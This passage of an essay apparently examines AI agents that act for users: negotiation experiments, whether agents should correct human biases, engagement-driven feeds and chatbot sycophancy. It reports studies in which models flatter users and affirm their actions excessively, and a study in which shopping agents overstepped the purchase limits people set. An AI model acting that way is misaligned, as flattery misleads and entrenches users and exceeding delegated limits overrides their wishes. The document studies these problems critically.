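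Anthropic ran three more markets in parallel to compare models. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting an agent running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less, which is substantial given the median price of $12. Some participants had asked their agent to bargain aggressively, but this had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for those participants' higher asking prices.

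Users' traits can also affect results through the instructions they write. In the marketplace described in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them. Prices and other outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. They also varied with the users' personality and gender, although the agents had no direct information about either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in human negotiations, so a trait that helps someone bargain in person could hurt them when they delegate.

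*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) argues that a delegated negotiator should be judged by whether it advances its principal's economic interests, not by whether it bargains like a person. This test works well for a company buying supplies, because the company's interests are mostly financial. It works less well for Mark, a participant in Project Deal who wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. An agent that haggled to save him 3 dollars would have failed him by undermining that goal.

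### Human-like on average but unlike the user

Suppose half of all users would accept Ada's bet and half would refuse it. An agent that accepts for a random half of its users matches the human average exactly, but it agrees with its own user only half the time. A designer who checked only the averages would think the agent copied human behaviour perfectly.

This weakens the argument that an agent should have human biases because it represents a person. Ada's agent represents her only if it shares her attitude to losses. If it also favours the first product it sees, it adds a bias that doesn't benefit her. The argument still applies to agents that designers fit to each user, and Ellis and Huang found that as few as two well-chosen past choices could be as informative as written instructions. But the fit was worst for people with many biases, for whom the decision to copy or correct those biases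 matters most.

The other arguments for human-like agents are weakened less, because an agent can follow a convention or hold out for a fair offer without resembling its particular user.

Users may not notice a poor match. Among participants for whom one of the two agents was more accurate, only 56 percent delegated to that agent, a rate Ellis and Huang could not distinguish from guessing. In Project Deal, people rated the weaker model's deals just as fair as the stronger model's. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one mixed market and the stronger model in another, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one.

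A model's own errors can also affect many users at once. If a thousand investors each misjudge a price in their own way, some of their mistakes cancel out, but if their agents all run on the same trend-chasing model, the agents may all buy at the same time. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn of such correlated choices in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, but add that there isn't yet enough evidence to know how often people let AI make important decisions for them.

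Many people seem unwilling to delegate the final step of a task to an AI agent. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 percent would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. The paper also reports a study in which 15 people judged how far an agent should go in 270 shopping cases. The 16 models tested did not reliably stay within those limits, and some went ahead even when the product was a poor match for the user.

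## Which human biases are mistakes, and who decides

Before an agent can correct one of Ada's biases, somebody has to decide that the bias is a mistake. Predicting her choices accurately or watching her for longer doesn't settle that question. Welfare economists have argued about the same question, mostly with governments in mind.

### One bet and a hundred

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, a short 1963 paper, the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he offered to take 100 such bets. He thought one toss was too few for the law of averages to work in his favour. Over 100 tosses he would have won $5,000 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing anything.

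Samuelson considered this a fallacy. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had already won or lost. After 99 tosses he would rather skip the last one, so 99 tosses are better for him than 100. By the same reasoning 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. An expected-utility maximiser who would refuse one bet at every level of wealth he might reach must also refuse the series of 100.

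Ada's hundred tosses are riskier. Her average gain is 500, but she has a 31 percent chance of an overall loss and about a 7 percent chance of losing more than 1,000. If she ends behind, her average loss is about 700.

Samuelson's argument shows that refusing one bet and accepting a hundred are inconsistent under expected utility theory, but not which choice to give up. There is good reason to doubt the refusal. Suppose Ada maximises the expected utility of her wealth, each extra unit of money is worth no more to her than the one before, and she would refuse her toss however rich she was. Let r be the utility she would lose by losing her first 100.

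- Since she refuses the toss, winning 110 adds at most r. She would refuse again after winning, so the next 110 adds at most 10/11 of r, the one after that at most 10/11 of that amount, and so on. However much she wins, the total gain stays below 11r.
- Losing a first and a second 100 costs at least r each. The third and fourth cost at least 1.1r each, the fifth and sixth at least 1.21r each, and so on. Losing 1,000 costs at least 12.2r.

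She would therefore have to turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 or winning a billion. Almost nobody would defend that choice, so a settled attitude to wealth can't explain why a well-off person refuses the coin toss.

Loss aversion explains it better. Suppose a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, leaving aside prospect theory's other adjustments. One toss is then worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −57.5 to Ada. If she feels the result of every toss, a hundred are worth −5,750. If she feels only the final total, winning totals add 716 to her expected total and losing totals subtract 216, so the hundred tosses are worth 716 − 2.25 × 216, or about +230.

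The same dislike of losses can therefore make refusal sensible or mistaken. If Ada would hear about each toss as it happened, refusing would spare her about fifty unpleasant moments, and she can decide whether that is worth 500. If her agent could make all the tosses overnight and report only the total, those moments would never come, and refusing in order to avoid them would be a mistake about the facts. She might still refuse without error, for example because a shortfall of 700 would leave her unable to pay the rent.

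### Setting choices aside

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is good for people from their choices alone, without guessing at the true objectives behind those choices. Roughly, tea is better for Ada than coffee if she never chooses coffee when tea is available. If she chooses tea from one menu and coffee from a differently worded menu with the same drinks, their framework ranks neither drink above the other.

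Deciding which biases are mistakes requires distinguishing the options themselves from the conditions under which someone chooses, such as the wording, the default or the date. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red when a planner picks it for you, so colour belongs to the option. The description "chosen by Ada on 1 April" stops being true if her agent chooses instead, so the date is a condition of choice. The test suits software agents well because they are built to make decisions for people.

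Bernheim and Rangel would ignore a choice if the person had misunderstood her options. She may have overlooked some of them, forgotten a relevant fact, forecast the consequences wrongly or learned too slowly from experience. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know the traffic comes from the right. A choice is a mistake, in this sense, if the person misunderstood her options when she made it and it conflicts with what she chooses when she understands them. They also suggest that it may sometimes be right to ignore choices that don't fit a coherent pattern, even if the person understood her options, but they admit they can't define coherence precisely.

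Suppose Ada refuses 100 tosses when her agent describes them one at a time, but accepts when it shows her the range of possible totals. Her choices conflict, so the agent needs evidence that one of them rests on a misunderstanding. Before showing her the totals, it could ask how likely she thinks she is to end up behind. If she says 60 percent, it has grounds to disregard the refusal. If she says 30 percent and still refuses, the agent has no sign that she misunderstood.

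Ada can't resolve the conflict just by choosing which of her choices should count. That would be another choice, made on a particular day and in response to a particular description of the options, and she could reverse it with a further choice.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, offer a simpler standard, which is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard leaves the judgement to Ada but doesn't specify when she should make it or what she should know by then. She might condemn the bets on the morning after a loss and approve of them when she sees the total for the year.

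### No rational person underneath

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to any search for corrected preferences. They argue that searching for them means picturing a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that produces errors. The inner agent has authority over what is good for the person, but nobody has described its psychology, and economists simply assume that it is rational.

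The objection is strong in Ada's case. Even if she made no errors of arithmetic or memory, and so knew the average gain and the chance of ending behind, those figures would not determine how much she should mind a loss. An agent that serves her idealised preferences may therefore find several acceptable answers, or none, instead of one.

The objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's narrower idea of a mistake, because the American pedestrian can prefer not to be hit by a bus without having a perfectly rational inner self. Also, not everyone who defends some form of corrected preferences accepts the picture of an inner agent. *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach it criticises.

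Infante and colleagues argue that policy should help people choose instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences. An agent that followed this approach would give Ada the figures and a way to change her instructions, then do what she decides. This works while she is available, but the agent still needs a default for when she isn't.

### Temptation, anger and expected regret

The person in the earlier example planned in February to do seven hours of work on 1 April and then put it off. Bernheim and Rangel treat the date on which she chooses as a condition of the choice, and they don't favor either the plan or the delay. Some people trust the February plan because temptation was far away, while others trust the later choice because only then could she feel what was at stake. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if only plans made in full at one moment count, the best way for a present-biased person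 to spread spending over time is the one she would pick at the start. This result depends on the decision to ignore choices made step by step.

They do treat some choices to take addictive drugs as mistakes. They cite neuroscience evidence that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when the user meets cues associated with the drug. They would therefore rely on choices made elsewhere, such as a commitment to stay away, because choices made near those cues rest on bad information. No comparable evidence applies to someone who puts off dull work.

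By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, a smoker who asks for help with quitting has already judged smoking to be a mistake. On the view of Infante and colleagues, an agent could offer to lock in the 1 April date without deciding which choice reflects what the person really wants. But the offer isn't neutral, because the person will probably accept it in February, when planning ahead, and decline it on the morning of 1 April, when tempted to procrastinate.

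Anger at unfairness is harder to call a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel regard hunger and moods as part of a person's situation, so Ada's anger doesn't disqualify her rejection of an offer of 20 out of 100. A false belief would disqualify it, for example if she thought the proposer had chosen the split when a coin toss had decided it. A mood left over from a quarrel can also mislead her if she signs a year's contract in anger and wrongly expects to still be angry next month.

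If Ada judges the rejection herself, she may approve of it that evening and regret it when a bill arrives. Infante and colleagues' objection gives no reason to treat the Ada who thinks about the bill as more authentic than the one who minds unfairness. Before any offer arrives, her agent could ask her what she would reject and how much she would give up to do so, so that she would at least consider the cost when deciding.

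Delegation also changes what she gets. If the agent accepts 20, the proposer has still treated her unfairly, and if it rejects the offer, she loses the money without the satisfaction of refusing in person.

Expected regret contains a forecast that an agent can check. Suppose Ada is offered a coin toss that wins her 110 or loses her 100, and she would pay R to avoid the regret of losing. The bet is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × (100 + R) = 5 − R/2, so she should refuse if R is more than 10. If she expects R to be 30, the bet looks worth −10. If she usually forgets a loss by the next morning, and R is actually 4, the bet is worth 3. Her refusal would then be a mistake in Bernheim and Rangel's sense, because she has wrongly forecast a consequence. The agent could find this out by recording how she expects to feel after small losses and how she actually feels.

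If Ada's forecasts of her regret are accurate, the refusal isn't a mistake, because even a perfect reasoner can dislike regret. But she may feel less regret when her agent made the decision, or she may blame the agent, so her forecasts about her own decisions may not apply to decisions the agent makes.

### A platform that sees only behaviour

Many systems act on users' impulses even though nobody decided that impulses should count. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host can't tell whether the guest wants more or would prefer that someone take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it, because the guest probably didn't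 eat the salad on impulse.

The user in the model has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. Each post or video appeals to the impulsive side with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness". If it does, the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise the forward-looking side decides whether to leave. An item is worth v on average while she is still interested, the time it takes is worth W elsewhere, and after each item she stays interested with probability q. Then

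average items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers those she consumes after losing interest. She foresees all this, and stays away if a visit would be worth less than nothing. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
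|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As a platform raises p, the user's visits get longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p changes, the longest visits are worth nothing to her. If the platform instead made its content interesting for longer, with p = 0 and q = 0.95, she would also consume 20 items per visit, but each visit would be worth 20 to her. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits which of these has happened.

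Some moreishness can be good when more moreish items are also more enjoyable. For example, if enjoyment (v) rises from 2 to 3 as moreishness (p) rises from 0 to 1, a visit has its highest value, 14.7, at p = 0.68. A rule against anything that appeals to impulse would therefore hurt users too.

The model contains no data and assumes that the forward-looking side's wishes are the person's actual preferences. Infante and colleagues would reject that assumption. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the people who delete their accounts are often heavy users. This is hard to explain if heavy use always means satisfaction.

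### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared behaviour with stated wishes on a real platform. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The algorithm predicted what each user would engage with, for example by replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

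The table gives the effect of the algorithm compared with the latest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
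| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, but in politics it selected angrier tweets than they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated as most wanted. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's considered wishes can therefore also be biased, and an agent that followed them would serve that bias. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. That rule takes account of people other than the reader,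 who aren't represented by engagement or the reader's wishes.

The third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, and the algorithm had selected half of them. A platform with millions to choose from might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The study also covers a single moment, so it can't show whether the feeds change anyone's views for long.

### Chatbots that agree

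A chatbot can satisfy a person's wish to hear that they are right. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by AI systems sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the forum's verdict was yes.

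In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

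Because this experiment had no neutral chatbot, some of the difference may come from the criticism and not from the flattery.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Brief chats with agreeable bots made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while chats with disagreeable bots did the opposite. One-sided facts caused the change in views, and validation made the chats enjoyable. Participants considered the agreeable bots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

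*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with an assigned chatbot or used none. Those with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions afterward than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. In a separate test, 500 people tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

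In the largest study of decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people each did ten tasks from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it and forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The AI gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but the chats still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the chats to drive people further apart.

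Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people adjust for the flattery they are used to and still learn something from the advice. In tasks with a correct answer, the chats made people more accurate. A chatbot told to flatter more brought people together less, but did not push them further apart than having no chat. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann add that in the experiments on political topics, standard chatbots did not change attitudes, though versions made more explicitly agreeable or disagreeable sometimes did.

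These findings can all be true, because flattering advice can be worse than frank advice and still better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with a critical one. The subject probably matters too, since a chatbot has plenty of facts to offer about investments but hears only one side of a quarrel. Agreement also doesn't always come with more facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment where people had to discover a hidden rule, and a popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

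### Later endorsement as a test

One way to identify mistakes is to ask people afterwards. Ada's refusals were mistakes by her own standard if she later wishes her agent had overruled them, but not if she is glad it respected them. This test is attractive because it requires no theory of an inner rational self and allows two people with the same bias to give different answers.

Asking people to judge a system is unreliable when the system has changed their judgment. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering chatbot made people surer of themselves and also earned more trust and higher ratings. Anyone who relied on those ratings would conclude that the flattery had helped. The same problem arises with Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories.

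Telling people about the influence helps somewhat. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who found out that ChatGPT had been flattering them. Some lost motivation and began to doubt their work, so their earlier approval had depended on not knowing. Others still valued the validation, including a woman who credited it with improving her mental health. Their approval is better evidence because they still gave it after learning about the flattery.

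Telling users that a chatbot might be flattering them is only a partial remedy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who reason perfectly from what a chatbot tells them. Users who knew about the possible flattery spiralled into false beliefs much less often than those who didn't. But they still generally did so more often with a flattering bot than with one whose falsehoods were unrelated to their views.

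A designer can also use a comparison group. Suppose 80 percent of people with a flattering agent are glad they didn't apologise after a quarrel, compared with 45 percent of similar people with a neutral agent. The flattering agent then accounts for 35 points of the approval. The comparison doesn't show which group is right, since flattery might have relieved some people of guilt they didn't deserve. Asking the other person in the quarrel would help answer that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not rely on approval here, because an assistant that manipulates its user breaks the norms of its role whatever the user says later.

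Influence weakens approval much more than it weakens complaints. Suppose that, without any influence, people later endorse 80 percent of their good decisions and 30 percent of their bad ones, and that a flattering agent raises these figures to 95 and 85 percent. If half of all decisions are good, the chance that a particular decision was good is:

| What the person says later | Without influence | With flattery |
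|---|---|---|
| Endorses the decision | 73% | 53% |
| Disowns the decision | 22% | 25% |

When people are flattered, an endorsement is hardly more informative than a coin toss, but a complaint is almost as informative as it is without flattery. The figures are invented, and the result depends on flattery making people reluctant to disown both good and bad decisions. If it does, a designer who wants to know whether an agent was right to overrule Ada's dread of losses should give more weight to her complaints than to her thanks, and should have someone other than the agent ask her.
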